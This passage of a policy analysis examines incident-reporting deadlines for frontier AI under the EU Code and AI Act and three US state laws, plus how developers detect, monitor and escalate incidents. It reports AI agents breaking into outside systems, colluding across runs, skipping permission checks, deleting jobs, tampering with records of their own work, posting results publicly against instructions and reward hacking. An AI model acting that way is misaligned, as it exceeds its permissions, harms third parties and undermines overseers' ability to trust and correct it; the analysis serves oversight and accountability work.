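Signatories may miss these deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", which the chapter also leaves undefined. The day counts are upper limits, because signatories also commit to reporting "without undue delay". If a company knew on the first day that its model had helped an attacker shut down a bank's systems, and had the report ready on the second, it would risk breaching that commitment by waiting until the fifth to file.

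The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days for reports on general-purpose models. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires reports "without undue delay", and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* repeats the phrase. A company that has not signed the chapter, such as Meta, therefore has no fixed deadline and cannot cite one to show that it reported on time. If it took twelve days to report a death, it would have to persuade the Commission that the delay was justified, and the Commission would no doubt point to the ten days that its competitors accept.

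### What the first report contains

California's reporting form must cover four things:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York's form has the same four items. The Illinois form does too, although a separate sentence in the Illinois act on what a developer must disclose lists only the first three.

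A developer could fit all of this on one page. Only the reasons are likely to take long to write, because the company must apply the legal definition to facts it is still investigating. The list does not require the developer to name the model, identify the victims or describe what it has done to stop the incident, though a sensible "plain statement" would cover all three.

The company should also expect people outside the receiving office to read the report. California's Attorney General and Cal OES may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has a similar rule, while New York lets its office decide whether to weigh those risks. If a company needs to include a technical detail that would help an attacker, it should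 mark that detail clearly.

The European form is longer. The Commission published a template for serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) summarised the Commission's stated aim as making reporting consistent and transparent and helping providers meet their commitments under the Code.

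Commitment 9 lists nine items. The first report must cover seven of them:

1. when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and the person or group who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available to show how the model was involved;
6. what the company has done or intends to do;
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do.

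The company can file the other two later. One is a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The other is any related pattern the company found while monitoring the model after release.

The two lists only partly overlap. Only California requires a developer to explain why the event meets a legal definition and to state whether it happened during internal use, while only the AI Office requires the chain of events and a recommendation. The recommendation is the most unusual item. The company must consider, within days, whether a regulator should warn hospitals or alert other developers, when it may be the only organisation that knows enough to judge.

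Different teams hold the information for the European form, and two days is very little time to collect it if nobody has done so before lawyers decide that a report is due. The Code makes the deadline easier to meet by requiring signatories to provide information only "to the best of their knowledge". A signatory that does not yet have an item notes that it is missing and files anyway.

Lawyers may still worry that an early report will read as a confession. Under a recital to the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which notifying a breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice. The reporting sections of the state laws have no equivalent, but New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their acts. New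 York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### Later reports and records

A signatory to the Code must send the AI Office an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report covering all nine items within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company initially decides whether it has done so. It has some reason to declare an incident resolved early, because that ends the regular updates, but the final report would then have to explain a root cause the company might not yet have found.

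If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in its reports on the first one, but the first one's deadline still applies. This is useful when many copies of one agent misbehave in the same way.

According to act legal, the Commission's template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is a strange omission in a system that relies on updates. The Commission's draft template for the related reporting duty on high-risk AI systems does include one. A company can easily add this label to its reports itself.

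In the three states, by contrast, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but does not have to. It could file a single page, learn a month later that the incident was ten times worse, and have no duty under the reporting section to correct the report. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still break a separate rule in New York and Illinois, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. New York's office could also require corrections by regulation.

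The Code requires signatories to keep all relevant information for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The state reporting sections set no retention period for incident records, but a company that follows the Code will keep them anyway.

### An invented case: stolen weights and a later injury

Suppose it is March 2027, when all four regimes apply. A developer has signed the Code, and its most capable model is available in the EU and in all three states. On Thursday 4 March its security staff confirm that an outsider has copied the model's weights. On Sunday a hospital in the Netherlands calls to say that an intruder used an AI model to alter medication records, and that a patient received the wrong dose and is in intensive care. The hospital's investigators have found files on a compromised server that appear to come from the stolen model,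 and the intruder still has access to part of the network.

All times in the table are in California.

| Hour | Date | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Staff confirm the theft | The Code's 5 days start. No state deadline starts |
| 72 | Sunday 7 March, 09:00 | The hospital telephones | The 72 hours start in New York and Illinois, and the 24 hours start in all three states. The Code's 15 days for harm to health start. California's 15 days start if this counts as discovery |
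| 96 | Monday 8 March, 09:00 | | **Emergency warning due** |
| 120 | Tuesday 9 March, 09:00 | | **First report to the AI Office due** |
| 144 | Wednesday 10 March, 09:00 | | **New York and Illinois reports due** |
| 176 | Thursday 11 March, 17:00 | Engineers confirm that the attacker used the stolen copy | California's 15 days start if discovery requires confirmation |
| | Monday 22 March | | **California report due**, if the call counted as discovery. The Code's deadline for harm to health also expires |
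| | Friday 26 March | | **California report due**, if discovery required confirmation |
| | Tuesday 6 April | | **Update to the AI Office due**, if the first report went in on 9 March |

For the first three days, the company has a deadline only in Europe, and these statutes would not require it to tell any American authority that someone has stolen one of the most capable models in the world.

The Sunday call starts several deadlines. The company knows of a recent theft and an injured patient, and it has files that seem to match. That is surely enough for a reasonable belief that the attacker used its model, even if the company is not yet certain. The intruder could alter more records at any moment, so the danger is imminent and the company must tell an authority by Monday morning. The Dutch police or cybersecurity authorities look like the appropriate recipients. The statutes do not specify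 whether a foreign authority counts, so a careful company would also call the FBI.

Tuesday's report to the AI Office began as a report about stolen weights, but by then it must also cover the patient, because the company has to describe the resulting harm and who suffered it. If the report covers both, the company doesn't have to file a second initial report under the separate 15-day deadline for harm to health. The Code doesn't state whether a period of days ends at the hour it started or at midnight, and midnight in Brussels is 15:00 in California at that time of year. Filing by 09:00 avoids having to settle either the hour or the time zone.

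Two changes to the facts would change the European deadlines. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, for example by destroying records that nobody could reconstruct, the two-day limit could apply and would also expire on Tuesday. If the patient died on Friday 12 March, the company would have to report the death by 17 March if the ten days ran from Sunday's call, or by 22 March if they ran from the death. The text supports the earlier date slightly better, since the company already knew on Sunday that its model was probably involved in the attack. The company could avoid the uncertainty by telling the AI Office about the death immediately.

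The California deadline depends on what counts as discovery. It is 26 March if discovery requires proof, or 22 March if the hospital's account is enough. But the company will have told New York and Illinois on 10 March that it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred, so it gains little by waiting another two weeks to send Cal OES the same page.

If the company resolves the incident on 30 April, its final report to the AI Office is due by 29 June.

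### Other deadlines for the same staff

These incidents can also fall under laws that are not specific to frontier models. The security engineers and lawyers who handle the AI reports will often have to meet the obligations under those laws too.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Starting event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (EU data protection law) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
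| NIS2, Article 23 (EU cybersecurity directive) | Organisations in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, such as Alphabet and Meta | Determining that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days |
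| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, once the rules for those systems apply | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

Suppose that, in the invented case, the thief also copied European users' conversations and NIS2 covers the company. The NIS2 early warning is due at 09:00 on Friday 5 March. The fuller NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice are both due at 09:00 on Sunday 7 March, just as the hospital telephones. The people who know most about the intrusion will have to begin four more reports just after finishing two.

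Filing one report does not generally satisfy another reporting duty. The duties in the New York and Illinois acts apply in addition to those under other laws. Still, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* recommends that a company subject to both AI Act duties align its reporting processes where it can. The obvious way is to keep one factual chronology and write every report from it. Otherwise, the company may well give two regulators different dates for the same intrusion.

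### Can a company gain time by learning slowly?

All these deadlines depend on what a company knows, so it can delay a report by taking longer to find out. It might leave an alert in a queue, commission a thorough investigation with no end date, or reserve the word "determination" for the decisions of a committee that meets once a month. This is a serious objection to California's rule in particular.

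Thechosen trigger for the reporting clock has to be some kind of knowledge of the incident, and a legislature must decide how much knowledge is enough. If the clock started at the event itself, a company that found evidence of a six-month-old theft would already be in breach on the day it found it. Detecting the theft would then create a legal risk for the company and give it a strong reason to say nothing.

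Under the reasonable-belief wording in New York and Illinois, a company can't delay the reporting clock by waiting for a monthly committee to meet, because the clock starts when the company learns the facts, not when someone decides what they mean. The wording also somewhat limits the delay from a slow investigation, since the company can't wait for certainty. But if nobody opens an alert, the clock may not start, because the company could argue that it hasn't learned the facts. The only remedy for that is a separate duty to look, such as the one California attaches to a developer's published framework.

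The wording also leaves open whose knowledge counts. Courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. If that holds here, the 72 hours may start when an engineer learns of the incident, long before any lawyer does. The question is harder when one employee knows about the theft, another has taken the hospital's call, and the two haven't spoken. A regulator would say that the company had all the facts, while the company would say that no single employee knew enough to form a reasonable belief.

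Ireland's Data Protection Commission answered a similar question under European data protection law when it fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020, partly for notifying a breach late. Staff at Twitter's American parent had recognised the problem by 3 January 2019, but the Irish subsidiary that was legally responsible learned of it only on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, and that a failure in the group's internal process did not excuse the delay. An American court would not be bound by this reasoning, but the case shows that a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can be read as starting when a competent company would have become aware of it.

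Developers have much less good-faith reason to wait when they can file provisional reports. A signatory to the Code can file a report with gaps, and a developer in any of the three states can file a short statement and amend it later. The state form is stricter in one respect because the developer must explain why the incident qualifies, but it can do so by stating what it believes and what it has yet to confirm. Provisional filing does not stop a company that would rather not report at all from investigating until the evidence is overwhelming.

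American securities law deals more directly with a company that might delay the start of the clock. Companies have four business days to report an incident after determining that it is material, and they must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, so that they can't postpone it to gain time. California has no such limit on the inquiry that comes before discovery, and adding one would probably do more good than shortening its 15-day deadline.

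The limited evidence from these older regimes suggests that some companies respond to a deadline by reporting too much. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, then deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, said that about a third of the calls to its breach line were about breaches that did not need reporting. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to stop using the form for material incidents when they had not yet decided whether an incident was material, which some had evidently done to avoid having to defend a late decision.

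Both observations are only modestly reassuring. Regulators can see over-reporting more easily than a failure to report, so both observations leave out the companies that delayed or never filed. They also don't show that a deadline made anyone detect breaches sooner. Frontier developers have an excuse that is less available to a company that has lost customer data, because reasonable lawyers can disagree for weeks about conditions in the definition of a critical safety incident.

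A regulator can police late reporting only if it knows when the company discovered the incident. California's four items and the nine in Commitment 9 include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so a long gap between the incident and the report could mean either slow reporting or late detection. The public has even less information. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report over its agents' use of a German wiki but declined to say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

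The European Commission has drafted a better form for high-risk systems. Its *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time it was detected, and the date the company became aware that it was reportable. An official who saw three weeks between the last two would know to ask about the delay. Cal OES could probably add these fields to its own form without new legislation, since the statute lists what the form must include and does not forbid additions.

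## Detecting incidents in products, company systems and model testing

A developer that is bad at noticing incidents can report them very late without missing a deadline. The first sign of an incident may reach almost any team. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several sources, including what staff notice in ordinary use of its models, automated review of sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users.

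According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the signs of trouble with its agents between May and July 2026 came from equally scattered sources: an internal team, a network monitor, an outage, an alert about account activity and a public post by Hugging Face. The report says the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### Misuse monitoring and user reports in products

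Developers screen product traffic with classifiers, automated filters that recognise prohibited content. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of the company's released models in real time and block activity such as writing malware. A blocked request can leave a record of the account, the text and the time. Product staff see these records and user complaints first.

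Such filters work best for misuse the developer has anticipated. They also cover only what people and models write, while most of the legal definitions depend on what happens afterwards. In the invented case of the man who died after months of chatbot conversations, the company could have stored every conversation and still not known of his death until his family contacted it.

The developer sees even less when another business builds a product on its model. For example, a company that runs a medical chatbot knows who its patients are and receives their complaints, but the developer sees only requests from one business account and may not realise that patients are involved. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it sees no traffic from people who run their own copies.

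### Security alerts on networks and credentials

Security teams record logins, permission changes, connections between machines, and the use of credentials such as passwords and access keys. Signatories to the European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter must install intrusion-detection tools on all their networks and devices, or achieve the same result by other means, and have a security team watch the alerts. They must also set up alerts for when someone copies unreleased model weights to a device the company does not manage.

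These tools detect events well but are poor at showing who caused them or why. For example, an agent that uses a valid credential on a permitted route can look like any other program.

Developers sometimes first learn of an incident from the damage it causes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, describes a case in which outdated instructions led an agent to launch sub-agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside monitoring. Staff found out about them only because one deleted a large number of computing jobs. An alert about missing jobs or a crashed service usually goes to the engineers who keep systems running. Their priority is to restore the service, and they may well do so before anyone asks whether an agent caused the failure.

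Network monitoring also tends to cover only the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Neither company knew that the environment had a live internet connection.

### Automated review of actions and reasoning

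The transcript of an agent's run contains its instructions, the commands it issued and the results. It can also include the reasoning that many models write before they act. Developers use another model to flag suspicious transcripts, and frontier-risk or other research staff usually see these first. Transcripts come closest to providing the evidence required for the deception category.

The review can happen during the run or afterwards. Anthropic's alignment risk update of April 2026 treats these separately, as blocking interventions and asynchronous monitoring. A review after the run cannot stop the model's actions. Checking each action as it happens can, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that every step of a long task can look acceptable while the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor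 that follows a whole session as it develops and can pause it.

A transcript can mislead a reviewer who shares the agent's mistaken beliefs. Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access, and for most of each run the models believed the real companies they attacked were part of the exercise. A reviewer who also believed the environment was sealed could have read the transcript as a successful test. Comparing the transcript with the network log would have exposed the mistake.

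A monitor that reads one run at a time can also miss agents in different runs working together, as happened at OpenAI. A model's written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on that reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

Developers can catch a problem before it becomes an incident by monitoring a model during training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without completing the task.

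### Observations by staff

People can report problems that don't fit any monitor's categories. OpenAI found that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures its existing tests had missed. In one case, the model posted its results to a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions were to post them only in the company's Slack. OpenAI paused access to the model while working on the problems.

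The first person to notice something odd is often a researcher working on something else, who may take it for a bug or a funny story. Unlike an alert from a monitoring tool, a casual remark to a colleague leaves no record unless somebody writes it down. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that staff actively use and that lead to appropriate action. But even attentive staff see only a small part of what a model does, because nobody can read tens of thousands of runs.

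### Notice from victims, customers and researchers

Victims can notice harm that the developer can't see, but they don't always. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had detected the intrusion. A victim that does notice an intrusion may not know that the intruder was an AI model, or whose model it was.

Outside researchers are sometimes better placed to detect incidents because they know which model they are testing. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

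Reports from outside the company can also reach staff who don't handle incidents. A hospital might call a support line, a journalist might contact the press office, and a bereaved family's lawyer might contact the legal department. Staff in all three need to know where to forward such a report, and they need to forward it the same day. If someone tells the press office that the company's model was involved in a death, the Code's ten-day reporting period may already have started.

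### What the Code requires developers to track

Commitment 9 requires signatories to watch outside sources, including police reports and social media. Users and downstream businesses must be able to find out how to report an incident to the company or directly to the AI Office.

Signatories must also "consider" a longer list of methods, including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people are using the model. This obligation is weak because a signatory could consider most of the list and adopt little of it, though it must still monitor its released models in some appropriate way.

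The Code requires a signatory to tell downstream businesses about the reporting channel, but does not require those businesses to use it. A developer that wants prompt notice could set a deadline in its customer contracts and list the details it will need, such as the model version, the time and the identifiers of the requests involved. Without those details, it may spend the first days working out whether its model was involved.

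Most of the suggested methods suit released models. The Code defines post-market monitoring as starting when a company places a model on the market, so this monitoring does not cover a research model that never leaves the company. The commitment to track serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, including its development, when the suggested methods are much less helpful.

Under the European Commission's text, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' tests without the evaluator's express permission. This rule is a reasonable way to protect the tests' integrity, but it could leave a developer without a transcript of a run in which its model attacked someone. Developers and evaluators should therefore agree on access for safety purposes before the tests begin.

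### Records that must exist before the incident

Most items in the European report depend on records that the company was already keeping when the incident occurred.

| The report must cover | Record needed beforehand | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Times from synchronised clocks on every system involved | Security team |
| The model involved | The exact model version, linked to the account or test run that used it | Product or research team |
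| The chain of events | Commands, use of tools and network connections | Research and security teams |
| The inputs and outputs behind the root cause | Prompts, instructions, outputs and any written reasoning | Product or frontier-risk team |
| Safeguards that failed | Which filters and monitors were running, and the alerts they produced | Whoever configured the product or test |
| Related near misses | A log of all internal safety events | Incident response staff |

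Investigators can use these records much faster if they share an identifier that links one run's instructions to its network connections. In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads shared a credential for an internal software service, so the credential alone would not show which workload was responsible for a logged action. The logs should also be stored where a model can't change them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own work, though none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

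Two cases at Anthropic show how much records matter. The company had kept transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. Staff began reviewing them on 23 July 2026, found signs of internet access that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. The transcripts made the reconstruction quick, but nobody had picked out the relevant ones in the roughly three months since the first incident in April. In the case of the deleted computing jobs, Anthropic believed the agent had meant to delete only its own, but the company could not confirm this because it had no monitoring record.

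Keeping full records of customers' conversations raises privacy problems, and the Code's suggested methods include privacy-preserving logging. Privacy is much less of a concern for internal tests. Anthropic, for example, ran the cybersecurity tests on infrastructure with no access to its customer data. A developer has little reason to discard transcripts of internal tests early, apart from storage costs and perhaps fear of what they contain.

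### Why internal use was the weak point

OpenAI acknowledges that research work, including training and evaluation, often lacks the safeguards it provides for customers. There is good reason to omit them in capability tests, because a company learns very little about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack if a filter blocks the attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their cybersecurity tests without the usual filters, and Anthropic's tests also ran without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests can also alert staff to them, so removing it can deprive the company of a source of warnings.

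Leaving the filters on only to raise alerts, without blocking anything, would achieve little in a hacking test. The model is supposed to be hacking, so a filter for dangerous cyber activity would flag nearly every run, whether the target was a practice machine or a real company. A useful monitor needs a way to identify which machines the test allows the model to attack, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors that information.

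Even where developers had monitoring, its coverage was uneven. OpenAI's automated review of written reasoning had focused more on staff use of coding agents than on research. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It named third-party evaluations as the most important thing its work had missed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

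From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* include preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" as well as through products. That is the right goal, but to meet it, someone has to keep a list of every place the company's models run and check which monitors cover each one.

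Reviewing a sample is also a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six had led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. The company's post does not give the size of its earlier samples. If reviewers had read a random 10% of the runs and recognised every bad one they saw, they would have had about a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6). Four of the six runs involved the same organisation and count as one incident, so the chance of finding all three incidents would have been about 0.3%. With a 1% sample, the chance of finding any bad run would have been about 6%. Reviewers would do better to start with the runs that made any outside connection.

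### How many alerts can people check?

Automated review of every transcript avoids the sampling problem, but people still have to check what the monitor flags. Their workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and the published tests provide little information about it.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no percentages. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested.

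The replay favors those safeguards because OpenAI built them after studying the failures. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on both. OpenAI says it has kept tuning the long-session monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently common enough to be a nuisance.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces a great many alerts when real incidents are rare. All the numbers in this example are invented:

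- a developer's agents complete 200,000 runs a day;
- four of those runs contain a real incident, or one in 50,000;
- the monitor flags 90% of real incidents;
- it also flags 1% of harmless runs;
- a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alert and has six hours a day for the work, so can clear 24 alerts.

On an average day the monitor flags 3.6 real incidents (0.9 × 4) and about 2,000 harmless runs (0.01 × 199,996), for a total of about 2,004 alerts. If each reviewer clears 24 alerts a day, the company needs 84 reviewers on duty every day, including weekends, to clear them all within 24 hours (2,004 ÷ 24 = 83.5). If each works five days a week, it has to employ about 118 people, before allowing for holidays.

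| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 2,004 | 0.18% | 84 |
| 0.1% | About 204 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 0.01% | About 24 | 15% | 1 |

Suppose the company has the 1% monitor but only 60 reviewers on duty. They clear 1,440 alerts a day, and the backlog grows by about 564 a day. After a week it is nearly 4,000. If reviewers take alerts in order, a new one waits about 66 hours before anyone opens it, and the agent can continue what it was doing during that time.

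A second automated check can reduce the number of alerts that people must review. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real incidents, about 103 alerts a day reach a person, and five reviewers can clear them. But the share of real incidents that reach a reviewer falls from 90% to 81%, and over a year the second check discards about 131 real incidents that the first had caught. The company could limit the harm from these misses by sending the most severe alerts straight to a reviewer.

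Reviewers make mistakes too. With the 1% monitor, only one alert in about 557 is real, so each reviewer sees a real incident about once every 23 working days and could easily get into the habit of closing alerts.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments, the tasks and scoring systems on which it trains models, for faults such as broken tasks. If 10% of environments really are faulty, a monitor with the same 90% and 1% rates would be right in about 91% of its alerts. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. Reviewers who almost never see a real incident seem likely to dismiss a larger share of correct flags. A developer can measure this by adding known examples to the queue unannounced and counting how many the reviewers dismiss.

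## Triage and escalation: who decides and who must be told

When a reviewer takes an alert seriously, it has to reach someone who can stop a model, warn a victim or file a report. The laws let each company choose that person. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU Code and SB 53, divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and assurance, and has a separate section on readiness for serious incidents. Most of those roles concern decisions that take weeks, but during an incident a company also needs people who can decide within the hour.

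### Grading the alert

The on-call responder, usually an engineer who covers a shift in rotation, gives each alert a severity grade, which determines whom to wake and how quickly. The grade should depend on what could happen next, because most of the legal definitions turn on harm that nobody can see in the first hour. A company might use a scale like this one, in which the grades and times are invented:

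| Grade | Typical event | Whom the responder calls | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person is in danger, or a model is still acting on systems it has no permission to use | Security and frontier-risk leads, lawyer, duty executive | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Someone has copied model weights, or a model has reached an outside system or hidden its actions, but the activity seems to have stopped | Security and frontier-risk leads, lawyer | 1 hour |
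| 3 | A safeguard has failed, with no sign that a model or an intruder took advantage | Security and frontier-risk leads | Next working day |
| 4 | The alert was false | Nobody, but the log keeps the entry | None |

Many alerts won't clearly fit one grade. If the responder can't tell within half an hour whether an agent reached an outside system, the safer rule is to assume that it did, though this will fairly often wake people for false alarms. Anyone should be able to raise an alert's grade, but lowering it should require a second person from another team. A company that never has to downgrade an alert is probably grading its alerts too low.

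If the first person to assess a warning grades it as low severity, nobody else may ever look at it. In June 2026, a month before the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide how far to escalate an early warning about the company's agents.

### Joint review by security and frontier-risk staff

Neither the security team nor the frontier-risk team should be able to close a case alone if a model may have acted on its own. Security staff can establish what the model accessed and whether it is still active, but they need frontier-risk staff to judge whether its behaviour is new or alarming. If the two teams disagree about the severity grade, the higher grade should apply until the duty executive decides.

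The teams also need to work at the same time. Suppose a hospital calls at 22:00 on a Saturday to report that an agent running on the developer's model has ignored stop commands and injured a patient, and is still changing records. The on-call engineer takes an hour to confirm the report, and a security lead spends three more on the logs. At 02:00 on Sunday the security lead emails the frontier-risk team, which works on weekdays and reads the email at 09:00 on Monday. If the hospital's call counted as discovery, the 24-hour emergency warning was due at 22:00 on Sunday, 11 hours before the frontier-risk team learned of the incident.

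In this example, everyone worked reasonably fast except for one team that had nobody on call. Every team in the chain, including the lawyers, therefore needs an on-call rota.

### The decision to report

A lawyer should join the first call on any event of grade 1 or 2, because a company that waits until after remediation to begin its legal analysis could easily miss a 72-hour deadline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes potential incidents going through triage, investigation, escalation and remediation, and then a legal analysis of whether the company must report them. It also has staff collect the contents of the report from "the investigation and remediation phase". OpenAI may well run these steps in parallel, since the same document treats the legal analysis as part of its response.

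The decision to report requires both technical findings and legal judgement. A sensible division of labour is for the two technical leads to sign a statement of the facts, the lawyer to apply the definitions, and one named officer to decide. That officer could be the general counsel or the chief compliance officer, but should not be the executive whose product launch would slip if the company reported. The company could also file the report by default if the officer has not decided by hour 48. The state laws and the Code allow the company to correct the report later, and the default removes any advantage in delaying the decision.

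The legal entity on whose behalf an incident report is signed matters more than the person who signs it. The required contents of the four regimes' forms do not depend on the signatory. OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code. Twitter had a similar arrangement when the Irish regulator fined it, so OpenAI needs to tell its Irish company about an incident at the same time as it tells its lawyers in San Francisco.

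### Authority to stop a test or a training run

Stopping a model is a separate decision from reporting the incident and usually has to come first. The simplest rule is that any on-call responder may pause a test or training run, but only a senior person may restart it.

An engineer has good reason to hesitate before pausing a training run. Suppose the run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each (both figures are invented). A six-hour overnight pause would leave $600,000 of computing idle (50,000 × $2 × 6). The run could resume afterward, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. But few engineers would spend that much of their employer's money on a suspicion unless the company had told them in writing that they could.

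A pause can also harm customers who depend on the model, like the hospital with the booking agent in the earlier example, so someone from the product team has to say what will break. Responders should copy the agent's working files and memory before they shut it down, since those may be the only evidence of what it was trying to do.

xAI (2026) comes closest to a public rule on stopping. In its framework of June 2026 it says that it may "temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. The framework doesn't identify who makes that judgement.

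OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains more fully who decides, but the decisions are about releases. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a capable model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This procedure makes sense when a launch is weeks away, but it would be far too slow if an agent were attacking another company's servers.

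Developers also have to decide who may switch safeguards off before a test. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised this with Meta in August, after the company disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the public internet during a cyber evaluation and compromised a real target. She questions how Meta authorises reduced guardrails and how it detects anomalies in real time. The responder should have the phone number of whoever approves such a test, and that person should be reachable throughout.

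### Notice to executives and the board

Executives need to hear about a grade 1 event within minutes because some actions commit the whole company, such as withdrawing a product or telling another firm that the developer's model has broken into its systems. Directors can oversee the people running an incident, though they can't usefully run it themselves, so they should hear promptly about every grade 1 event. They should also hear about any event that management decided not to report despite objections from frontier-risk or security staff, because nobody outside the company will see that decision.

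OpenAI's framework does not name anyone who makes decisions about incidents. It is more specific about changes to the framework itself. It lists the officers who may propose them, including the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer and the General Counsel. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework does not commit to telling either board about an incident.

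### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic announced the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 and said it covers how the company responds to safety incidents. The announcement gives no roles, grades or time limits for these responses.

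OpenAI's framework refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has procedures for grading severity and notifying the right teams. xAI's framework assigns unnamed "risk owners" to watch for critical incidents and imminent threats. Their sources are internal testing, monitoring tools, staff, users and public comments on the social network X.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a single paragraph on governance. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not describe them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism is fair for incidents, which the framework mentions only in passing, mostly as something the company learns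 from after a model's release.

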